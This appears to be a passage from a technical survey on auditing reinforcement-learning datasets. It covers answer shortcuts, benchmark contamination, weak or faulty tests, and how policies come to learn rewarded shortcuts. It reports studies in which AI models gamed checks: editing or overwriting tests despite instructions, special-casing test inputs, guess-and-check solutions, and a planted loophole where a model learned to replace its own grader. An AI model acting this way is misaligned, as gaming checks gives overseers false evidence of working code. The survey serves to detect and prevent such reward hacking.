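Here λ is the weight of random guessing, and s is how strongly the model favors the right option for other reasons, for example because the other options are obviously wrong. The rate of spurious rewards is this chance multiplied by the probability of faulty reasoning.

Suppose λ = 0.5 and s = 0.6. With four options, faulty reasoning earns the reward 42.5% of the time. Adding six equally weak options lowers the rate only to 35%. Keeping four options but replacing the wrong ones with more tempting ones, so that s falls to 0.2, lowers it to 22.5%.

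To test the effect of tempting options, the researchers reduced ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, to the right option and one wrong one. They measured how tempting a wrong option was by its share of the model's wrong answers. They then trained models on these questions and tested them on questions with all ten options.

| Wrong option kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
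|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| All nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Models trained with the weakest option scored 3.1 and 6.8 points lower than those trained with a random one, while keeping the strongest gained less than a point. The main benefit comes from avoiding very weak options. Models trained with the weakest option also wrote shorter outputs and soon got many questions right on every attempt, after which they could learn nothing more from those questions. Options that were strong for DeepSeek-V3.1, a different and larger model, did slightly worse than random ones, so an option's strength depends on the model being trained.

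Even with the strongest option, two-option training did worse than ten-option training. Some of this gap may come from the change of format, because in other experiments the models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options.

The researchers then built a program that replaces weak options. In each of seven rounds, a language model writes a new wrong option, and the program keeps it if the policy chooses it more often than the weakest existing one. A separate check rejects options that mean the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer is "vitamin B1". Such options came up for 4.4% of 5,000 questions.

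Training on improved medical questions raised Qwen2-7B's average score on five medical tests from 39.4% to 42.6%, while training on the original questions raised it to 40.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's average rose from 48.6% to 51.9% with the improved questions and to 49.5% with the originals. The best version trained without answer options scored 40.9% for Qwen and 50.9% for Llama. Four of the five tests were multiple choice, which favored models trained with options. On the fifth, which required short answers, Llama did slightly better after training without options.

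The clearest evidence is the rate of spurious rewards, meaning the share of outputs with a right answer but faulty reasoning. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged samples of outputs, and people verified its judgments. The better medical options lowered this rate from 26.0% to 11.0%, and going from two options to ten on MMLU-Pro lowered it from 24.1% to 9.5%. Since a model wrote the new wrong options and people wrote the right ones, a difference in style could have become a new shortcut, as in SWAG. An options-only test on the finished questions would show whether it had.

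### Answers the model already knows

A policy can also earn the reward by remembering a problem. A guess test can't distinguish this from luck, but the partial-prompt test from the first section can, because it shows the model only the beginning of the problem. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the example about 2²⁴ exactly and answered 7, while Llama3.1-8B made up a different problem.

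The table shows how often two models, given the first 60% of a problem's text, completed the rest exactly on each of the six tests Wu and colleagues used.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 0% |

The two AIME tests are the fairest comparison because they come from the same competition in successive years. Qwen completed 6 of the 30 problems from 2024 and none from 2025. A general ability to predict mathematical text would have helped with both. Given only the first 40% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen answered 41.2% correctly.

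In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a newer model. Given only the first 80% of each problem, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58.2% of the problems in MATH-500 but none in AIME 2025. As a control, they cut off factual questions from SimpleQA, and the Qwen models were not consistently better than a Llama model at completing them.

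Correct answers alone are weaker evidence than word-for-word completions. AIME problems are harder than most of MATH-500, so a model might fail on them even if it could infer the missing text. A cut at 80% may also leave enough text to solve some problems. Word-for-word completion avoids both difficulties but misses problems the model saw reworded or translated. Tu and colleagues therefore describe the test as precise but not exhaustive, and recommend combining it with text searches and new problems.

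The test matters for training data as well as benchmarks. If a policy can already recite the answer to a training problem, the reward reinforces recitation. Keeping only the problems that a strong model solves reliably won't remove such problems.

### Training with rewards that ignore the answer

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that Qwen models improved on mathematics tests even when trained with random or incorrect rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two rewards. One gave the model a 1 at random half the time, regardless of its answer, and the other rewarded it for matching its most common wrong answer. Both rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 but either had little effect on a Llama model or harmed it.

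Much of this gain came from the prompt format. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much lower with the standard chat format than with the problem alone, and training in the chat format largely closed that gap. Format doesn't explain the whole difference between Qwen and Llama, however, and researchers disagree about what explains the rest.

To test whether memory was responsible, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Each was a random expression with up to 20 steps. The answers often had many decimal places, so they gave partial credit for a close answer. If a is the model's answer and b is the correct one, the reward was essentially:

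reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

On these problems, only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined it. The researchers concluded that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination.

Partial credit can also create a shortcut. One of their published examples subtracts a complicated fraction from 45² + 81², and the answer is 8586.000365. A policy that ignores the fraction and answers 8586 earns a reward of about 0.9998. A policy can't answer new problems from memory, but an auditor still has to check them for other shortcuts.

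Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), led by a different Wu, argue in *Mirage or Method?* that prior skill matters more than contamination. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics or logic problems with several kinds of reward. The table includes two logic tests from KOR-Bench, which is designed to depend little on prior knowledge. The completion column shows how often a model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly when given the first 60%.

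| Model and test | Exact completion | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 21.2% | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 0% | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Puzzle | 0% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 16.8% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama, Operation | 0% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, Puzzle | 0% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 15.6% |

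Neither model could complete the Operation problems, yet random rewards improved both models' scores on them. Random rewards had almost no effect on scores for the Puzzle problems, which neither model could do well. Wu, Wang and colleagues concluded that prior skill, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was right, predicts where random rewards will work.

The rule has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's score from 1.5% to 10.2% on SynLogic, a test classed as a poor match for the model's skills. Format also contributes to the gain on Operation, where rewarding only the format raised Qwen's score to 37.2%. Random rewards raised it to 53.6%, so format can't easily account for the whole gain.

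Yan, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026) looked for signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training with incorrect rewards, the model assigned higher probability to MATH-500 answers but lower probability to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, another open model, both probabilities fell. They then copied internal signals from the trained Qwen model into the original one, layer by layer, and traced the recovered answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could raise or lower accuracy on contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

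These results support the memory explanation for MATH-500, but the method has a weakness. Yan and colleagues treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, but the model could also have improved by learning the format or using a skill it already had. They chose MinervaMath as one of their two contaminated tests because training with spurious rewards changed scores on it so much, although the same model completed only 0.4% of MinervaMath problems in the partial-prompt test.

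The two explanations are compatible. Wu and colleagues traced the effect of random rewards to the training method's limit on how much an update can change each token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit can take effect, and it pushes the probability back up. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and gets little net push in either direction. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. For Qwen on MATH-500, that may often be a remembered answer, but the explanation doesn't depend on memory and applies equally to a familiar method.

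A higher test score after training therefore isn't enough to show that the policy learned anything from the dataset. An auditor can get a baseline by training the same policy on the same problems with random rewards. Only the improvement beyond that baseline depends on the rewards being correct.

### Changing the problem

Contrast sets can show whether a model uses the information in a problem. They are easier to make for mathematics problems than for film reviews or photographs, because a program can often calculate the new answer.

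Small numerical changes test for recall and fixed guesses, while larger changes test whether the model understands why a method works. If we replace 2²⁴ with 2²⁴ × 3³⁶, then n has to divide both 24 and 36, and the answer is 5. A model that recognizes the original problem and counts the divisors of 24 will wrongly answer 7.

*MATH-Perturb* (2025) edits hard problems from the MATH dataset. Some edits leave the original solution method intact, and others make it fail. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites it among studies in which models' performance collapsed after such edits. A drop on edits that preserve the method suggests that the model memorized the original problems or used the numbers carelessly. A drop on edits that break the method is harder to interpret, since the new problem may be more difficult. Scores from people or from models that never saw the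 originals would help to show how much of the drop comes from added difficulty.

Some existing datasets contain natural contrast sets, because exam writers often reuse a problem with different numbers. Developers tend to delete these as duplicates. Albalak and colleagues used a filter that removes problems with similar meaning, including ones that differ only in their numbers, and it flagged nearly 28,000. Deleting these problems prevents a policy from seeing the same kind of problem too often, but it also removes pairs that would penalize a policy for giving one fixed answer. Developers might set some of these pairs aside for auditing.

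### Right answers by guess-and-check

A policy can also use all the numbers, write pages of reasoning and still avoid the intended method. In August 2026, Ren and colleagues studied what they call solution hacking, in which a model finds the correct answer by searching, guessing or extending a pattern, without a valid derivation. The term covers guessing a formula and adjusting its constants to fit, but not checking every possible case when that is an accepted method.

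They collected 3,528 solutions by 11 models to competition and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of up to three language models judged whether each solution took such a shortcut. The panel found shortcuts in 28.3% of solutions to competition problems and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts. On a separate set of 603 solutions to easy problems, the rate was 2.2%. The share of credited answers reached by shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1.

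Shortcuts varied by subject. In physics, 66% of them involved guessing a formula. In chemistry, 60% involved proposing an answer, often from memory, and checking only that it fitted the information given. Shortcut rates also differed between tests of similar difficulty, from 16% on PHYBench, a physics test, to 42% on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than formulas, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, keeping only integer answers makes a dataset more vulnerable to both guessing and searching.

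The panel agreed with human experts on only 75.4% of a labeled sample. It missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of valid solutions. Because the misses outnumbered the false alarms, Ren and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds. This reasoning holds for a sample like theirs, where about a third of the solutions were shortcuts, but it can fail when shortcuts are rarer. With the same error rates and a true rate of 10%, the panel would flag about 21% of solutions. The low rate on easy problems shows that false alarms are rarer there, but the figures for the strongest models could still be too high.

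People can also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. A model took the sixth root, searched for primes nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended number theory with a search. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves that the answer is right. Someone building a dataset to teach problem solving might be happy to reward this method.

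Three strong models received instructions that discouraged shortcuts and allowed them to say that they could not solve a problem rigorously. On hard mathematics problems, the strongest instructions lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 37.3%. Correct answers reached by shortcuts fell from 9.4% to 2.1% of problems, and correct answers without shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%, so valid solutions accounted for 6 of the 13.3 points lost. On competition mathematics, a milder instruction to show that the answer was necessary raised the share of valid solutions from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models had been taking shortcuts on problems they could solve properly.

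Ren and colleagues tested only finished models, but their results matter for training because a verifier that compares final answers gives these solutions full reward. The Kimi filter would miss many of these solutions because a model has to write out its candidates to search through them, which the filter doesn't allow.

Edits can make searching impractical while leaving the intended method usable. In the problem about perfect powers, a model can find the answer for 2²⁴ by trying each n from 2 to 24. If the exponent is 1,000,000, the search would take far too long to write out, but counting divisors is still easy. Since 1,000,000 = 2⁶ × 5⁶, it has 7 × 7 = 49 divisors, and leaving out 1 gives the answer 48. A policy that can run code could still search all million values in a moment, so an auditor has to consider the policy's tools when choosing the edit.

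## Programming tasks rewarded by tests

A policy receives more input for a programming task than for a mathematics problem. It gets a description and worked examples, sometimes a whole software project with its history, and sometimes the tests. An auditor has to find out how much reward a policy can earn from each of these, and how little a program has to do to pass the tests.

### What to hide and what to submit

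SWE-bench, the best-known set of software repair tasks, draws on public Python projects from the code-sharing site GitHub. In each task, a user had reported a problem (an issue) and a developer had fixed it by changing the code (a patch). The policy receives the text of the issue and the project's files (the repository) as they were before the fix, and must write its own patch. OpenAI (2026), in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, describes two kinds of hidden test, all of which the patch must pass. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others pass both before and after it and catch patches that break something else.

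An auditor can hide different parts of such a task, and each choice tests for something else.

| What the policy keeps | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|
| The task's title or identifier | The model remembers the fix |
| The issue without the repository | The issue contains the fix, or the model knows the project |
| The repository without the issue | The fault is obvious from the code, or the model remembers the fix |
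| Visible tests without the description | The tests are enough to write code that passes |

No repair task should depend on a record of later changes, so the auditor deletes only the version history and looks for a drop in score, like the seven points that Opus 4.6 lost on SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder's article *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped that benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the history.

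Hiding parts of the task doesn't show how weak the tests are, because a model that can't see the description will usually guess the task and try to write sensible code for it. It may never try a program that always returns "true", even if that program would pass. The auditor therefore also sends trivial submissions straight to the verifier, as with the do-nothing agents on τ-bench. The most useful are an empty patch, a program that always returns the same value, and a program that handles only the examples in the description.

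On SWE-bench, an empty patch should always fail, because every task has at least one test that fails on the original code. If an empty patch passes, the environment is broken or the test gives inconsistent results. If the policy can edit the test files, the auditor should also try a submission that changes only those files. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100% without doing any of the work.

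### How a constant program earns a reward

Suppose a dataset has five tasks, each asking for one function, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 if the function passes all its hidden tests.

| Task | Hidden tests | Constant that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Is a number prime? | 7, 13 and 29 are | True |
| Is a list in order? | [1, 2, 3] and an empty list are | True |
| Is a word a palindrome? | "level" is, "table" isn't | None |
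| Where is a number in a list? (−1 if absent) | 4 is absent from [1, 2, 3], and 7 from an empty list | −1 |
| What does a list add up to? | [1, 2] gives 3, an empty list gives 0 | None |

A policy that receives no input can submit "return True" every time, which passes two of the five tasks, so the floor is 0.40. A policy that receives only the kind of answer each task needs can submit programs that return True for yes/no questions, −1 for positions and 0 for sums, which passes three tasks. The shortcut reward for constant programs under this restriction is therefore 0.60. Correct programs get a reward of 1, so the excess of 0.20 over the floor is a third of the available gain. With five tasks, these figures only illustrate the calculation, but a large dataset with the same mix would give the same average reward.

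If the palindrome task's description gives "level" and "table" as its examples, a program that hard-codes the answers for those two words also passes. A policy that copies the examples' answers when the description includes them, and otherwise returns a constant, scores 0.80 without solving any of the tasks.

Each weak task needs just one more test with a different answer to rule out constant programs, because no constant can equal two different values. For the palindrome task, the tests need words that the description doesn't show. The choice of test matters. For example, a program that only checks whether a number is odd will pass a test that 8 isn't prime but fail a test that 9 isn't prime.

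### Naming the faulty file from the issue alone

A policy normally has to search hundreds of files for the one at fault before it can repair a project. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested whether ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could name that file when given only the project's name and the text of the issue. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file that the real fix changed.

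The paper compared SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that human experts had checked, with three other sources. The table gives the range across the ten models, using the values labeled on the paper's charts. The last column leaves out issues whose text contains a file path or an import statement.

| Source of the issues | Number | All issues | No path in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 50–70% |
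| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 50–65% |
| Mostly newer issues, same projects | 217 | 43–59% | 31–50% |
| Seven other popular projects | 245 | 46–56% | 31–47% |

Part of the explanation is that 27% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified contain the path information, which gives away part of the solution. An issue may also include a proposed fix that a policy can copy. But the models' lead on SWE-bench Verified remains when the issues with path information are left out.

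A score near 50% on other projects also shows that much of this ability doesn't depend on having seen the benchmark. An engineer who knows the library scikit-learn would look for a fault in its RidgeClassifierCV class among the linear models, and a model can do the same. The evidence for memorization is that scores are 10 to 20 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. An auditor could make this evidence more precise by adding a simple baseline for each project, such as the score for always naming the file that developers change most often.

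Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember both individual tasks and the benchmark's projects in general, but the paper's results conflict on the second point. In the text, models score 50% to 68% on newer issues from the benchmark's projects and less than 53% on issues from other projects, which would suggest that familiarity with a project helps. In the chart, scores for the two groups are nearly the same, which points to memory of individual tasks instead. Newer issues may also involve files that didn't exist when the models were trained.

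Naming a file earns no reward by itself, so these scores aren't a lower bound on the shortcut reward. Liang and colleagues also ran two tests of the fix itself, which is closer to what is rewarded. In one, they deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked eight of the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token sequences in each model's code that also occur in the real fix. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues and 13.9% on other projects.

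In the other test, the models saw only the code just before each change, without the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage word for word in 31.6% of the tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Some of these passages are short, so a model could complete a few by predicting ordinary code.

### Separating memory from skill

OpenAI found more direct evidence of memorization when it used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the issue and the fix, including the line numbers. The other two models recalled fixes when given short hints. These examples show that the models had seen some of the solutions, but not how much this raised their scores, because a model can remember a fix that it could also have worked out.

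Changing the surroundings while keeping the task the same gives a better estimate. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) disguised the projects in SWE-bench Verified. It reworded the issues, renamed files and functions consistently throughout each project, changed the order of definitions, and rewrote code near the fault without changing its behavior. Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". A program translated the agent's commands back to the original names, so the tests still worked.

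All four models did worse. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, GPT 5.1 from 44.6% to 36.2%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, 14.4 points, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Renaming caused most of the decline. On its own, it lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

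Names also help any programmer understand code, and "LedgerSuite" is a poor name for a set of database queries. The score may therefore have dropped because the disguise made the tasks harder, rather than because it kept the model from using what it had memorized. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 issues posted after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. A drop in the same proportion as before would have been only four or five tasks, which chance could have hidden. The number of steps the model took is more convincing evidence, since the disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new issues.

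*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) removed suspect tasks instead of disguising them. Its program first tests whether a model can complete rare snippets from a project. Success suggests that the project was in the model's training data. The program then checks whether the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. If both are true, it flags the task as contaminated. On three models with public training data, the program separated contaminated from clean tasks well and wrongly flagged about 10% or fewer of the clean ones.

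Without the contaminated tasks, the ten best submissions on SWE-bench Verified lost at most 11.8% of their overall success rate. The loss was below 10% on repairs that would take an engineer less than an hour, but above 20% on those that would take one to four hours. The loss also shrank from 42.5% for models from 2023 to 5.2% for models from 2025. Wu and colleagues conclude that newer models generalize better and that the benchmark still reflects real progress, but OpenAI argues that recent gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark.

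OpenAI shows what models can recall, while Wu and colleagues estimate how much the models' scores depend on that recall. A weakness of the estimate is that the remaining tasks may not be typical repairs, since they are mostly ones whose fix later disappeared from the project or changed beyond recognition.

A model may also remember too little of the original code to earn the reward. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has models build entire codebases from a specification, and measures what share of the 12-token sequences in their code also occur in the original project. The overlap exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks for each of Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, but eight other models never reached that level. A high overlap was far from guaranteeing that the code passed. Every part of a large project has to work, and remembering a few files isn't enough for that.

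### Wrong patches that pass

The developers who wrote the original fixes in SWE-bench also wrote the tests, which were meant to check one particular patch, not to reject every wrong one. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by strengthening the tests and rerunning old submissions.

The method has two stages. In the first, a language model writes extra tests, especially for lines near the fix that the original tests never run. In the second, a model makes small changes to the correct patch so that it becomes wrong but still passes the tests. Three models vote on whether each altered patch is wrong, and another writes tests to reject the wrong ones. The altered patches are a contrast set for the verifier because each is a small edit that should change the reward from 1 to 0.

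The top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, but 2,184 of them (19.8%) failed the stronger tests. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it from first place to fifth. An earlier attempt to add tests strengthened them for only 10 of the 500 tasks, while this one did so for about half. An audit may therefore find few weak tests because the search was not thorough enough.

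The *SWE-ABS* conference slides describe a sample of 100 rejected patches, of which 46% had faulty logic and 29% fixed the main case but missed related ones. The rest confused data types or failed on boundary cases such as empty inputs. Like the wrong programs that Zhang found in MBPP, these patches are serious attempts, so an empty patch or a constant program would expose almost none of the weak tests they passed.

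Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a similar share of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, although agents scored much lower on that benchmark. Adding tests doesn't help if they all vary the same thing. KernelBench, which rewards fast code for graphics processors, checks programs on random numbers but never changes the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated the measured rate of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

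### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because of contamination and partly because the tests reject correct solutions. Its audit covered 138 hard tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and about 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description. The rate among the other 362 tasks may be much lower, because tasks that a strong model keeps failing are the most likely to be faulty. Even if none of those 362 has a serious fault, about 16% of the benchmark does.

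In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need. One of these tasks is to change pylint, a tool that checks Python code, and its tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name isn't in the task description, so a correct patch that uses another one fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that aren't in the description. For example, the description of one task in the mathematics library SymPy covers a single problem, but the developer's original change fixed three, and the tests check all three.

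Hidden tests that require names the task doesn't clearly specify make memory more valuable. One Django task required a parameter, "edit_only", that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter may have appeared around Django 4.1, and supplied it. This was one of 31 tasks that the model solved although OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. In reinforcement learning, a task like this rewards the model only when it recalls or guesses the missing name. An auditor can find many of these cases by listing the names that the hidden tests require and searching for them in the description and the repository.

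OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, software agents working with a researcher marked 27.4% as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions. The engineers also marked 9.4% of the tasks as having tests so weak that incomplete work could pass, more than twice the agents' share.

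The best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests, lucky guesses and remembered or copied details could all have contributed, but it's impossible to tell from the pass rate alone how much each did.

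The two kinds of fault are hard to repair together because people disagree about what a task requires. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the issue is a request to change how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The original fix converts the password to text first, but 25 patches that passed the old tests don't. The stronger tests use a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and all 25 patches fail. Yu and colleagues count these patches as wrong because the new way of passing the password accepts only text. But the issue's summary doesn't mention non-text passwords, so a reviewer could equally say that the new test requires something the description leaves out. Stronger tests should therefore go through the same review as the original ones.

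### Tests that contradict the description

None of this shows which one a model follows when it can see both the description and the tests, since on a sound task the same code satisfies both. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests but not the description, so that a program that follows the description fails. A pass should then mean that the model did something else. This works like a contrast set, except that the edit changes the reward instead of the input's correct answer.

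Each task has two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test. For example, if a function should turn 2 into 4, the changed test requires 5. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds the changed one, so the function would have to turn 2 into both 4 and 5.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers submitted the original fix and an empty patch, and discarded any change that let either pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't run the check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

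Eight models attempted the tasks, with up to ten submissions each and feedback on failed tests. They could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks, and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were much lower on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks.

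The models cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also wrote code that recognized a test or gave different results for the same input. More capable models generally cheated more often, although Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the behavior.

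Small changes to the set-up had large effects, even though the flaw in the tests stayed the same:

- **Instructions.** On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% with a loosely worded prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On SWE-bench the effect was smaller, from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When models could flag a faulty task for a human and end the attempt, GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1 changed much less.
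- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests reduced the rate almost to zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making them read-only stopped edits to the tests but not the other methods.

SWE-bench normally hides its tests, so the high rates apply to datasets that show the tests to the policy. These rates also don't measure the share of undeserved rewards on ordinary tasks, because a model can pass an impossible task only by cheating but may solve an ordinary one before it looks for a shortcut.

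### When following the tests is reasonable

A model that follows the tests isn't always cheating. Programmers often treat tests as a more exact statement of what code should do than a written description, which can be vague or out of date. Some write the tests before the code. OpenAI's audits show that real tasks often have tests that require something the description omits, and on those tasks a model is rewarded for passing the tests.

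In a borderline example from Zhong and colleagues, the task was to make Django's MySQL code use the new names of two settings instead of the old ones. The altered test expected the old name to take priority when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave the old names priority and explained that it was preserving compatibility with older software. A second model, which was checking for cheating, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues count the code as a violation because the task was to stop relying on the old names, but they acknowledge that Claude may have misunderstood the task. Such explanations are one reason the checking models caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating on SWE-bench tasks, compared with 86% to 89% on LiveCodeBench.

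The models had instructions to stop when a test contradicted the description, which weakens this defense. The conflicting version weakens it further. A single wrong test might reflect a requirement that someone forgot to write down, but two tests that accept different results for the same input can't both reflect requirements. GPT-5's 54% on the conflicting tasks is therefore better evidence of cheating than its 76% on the one-off ones.

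Even on these tasks, a pass doesn't always prove that the model used a shortcut. In one published example, one test requires an error message to match the word "random_attr" and another requires it to match "prop". The description asks for an error about the missing attribute rather than the property. The original fix fails the second test, so the researchers kept the task, but a message that mentions both names would pass both tests without any trick. Their check shows only that two particular patches fail, so other reasonable patches might pass. An auditor who builds such tasks for a reinforcement learning dataset should therefore read a sample of the passing code before counting every pass as a shortcut.

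## Training runs: does an available shortcut become a learned one?

A model that cheats on an impossible programming task may have learned to do so in training, but the test doesn't show which training tasks caused this. A partial-input baseline shows that a dataset rewards a shortcut, but not that a policy will learn it. To find out whether it will, researchers have to train policies on tasks with a known shortcut and record the results. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, mostly with small models because each result takes many runs.

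### How a rare behavior grows

Suppose a policy takes a rewarded shortcut in 5% of its outputs. As with lucky guesses at mathematics problems, about 56% of groups of 16 outputs then contain the shortcut at least once, or about 18 of the 32 groups in a step with 32 problems. If nothing else in a group earns a reward, a single shortcut gets an advantage of about +3.9, the same as a lone lucky guess, and each of the other 15 outputs gets about −0.26. The update makes the shortcut more likely, so more groups contain it at the next step.

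Because of this feedback, rarity offers limited protection. If each step multiplied the odds of the shortcut by 1.1, the shortcut would grow from 5% to half of all outputs in about 31 steps. Starting from 0.1%, which is 50 times rarer, it would take about 72 steps, little more than twice as long. Real growth is less regular. At 0.1%, only one group in 63 contains the shortcut, so the early steps depend heavily on luck.

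Honest solutions slow the learning of a shortcut. If nine other outputs in the group already earn the reward, the shortcut's advantage is only about +0.77. The shortcut is therefore reinforced most strongly on problems that the policy can't yet solve.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) used a puzzle game to test when reinforcement learning picks up a rare behavior. They trained tiny models to open obstacles with one tool, then used reinforcement learning to see whether the models would learn to switch tools when the familiar one kept failing. Switching was the correct behavior rather than a shortcut, but a rare behavior of either kind has to spread in the same way. Across 400 runs, the best predictor of learning was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. The chance of learning to switch was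 10% with about 10 such groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. These thresholds are specific to this game and shifted when the researchers changed the learning rate.

For a fixed number of attempts, smaller groups produce more groups with at least one success. At a 5% success rate, 256 outputs give about nine such groups when divided into groups of 16, but only about four when divided into groups of 64. In one comparison with the same total number of attempts, the model learned to switch in 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 or 16, and in 1 of 10 with groups of 256.

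### One loophole in every problem, or 26 kinds

In December 2025, researchers planted a loophole in a set of short programming exercises from LeetCode. A submission could replace the check meant to grade it, and the prompt didn't mention this. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried it in 0.09% of outputs. At that rate, with 16 problems per step and a group of 16 outputs for each problem, about one group every four or five steps would contain an attempt.

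The policy found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. By the end of training at step 200, about 79% of its evaluation outputs were hacks. In another 14%, it solved the problem but still replaced the check. The same training without the loophole left hacking near zero, so the flaw in the grading caused the behavior. An auditor reading 1,000 outputs from the starting model would have had a 41% chance of seeing no attempted hack.

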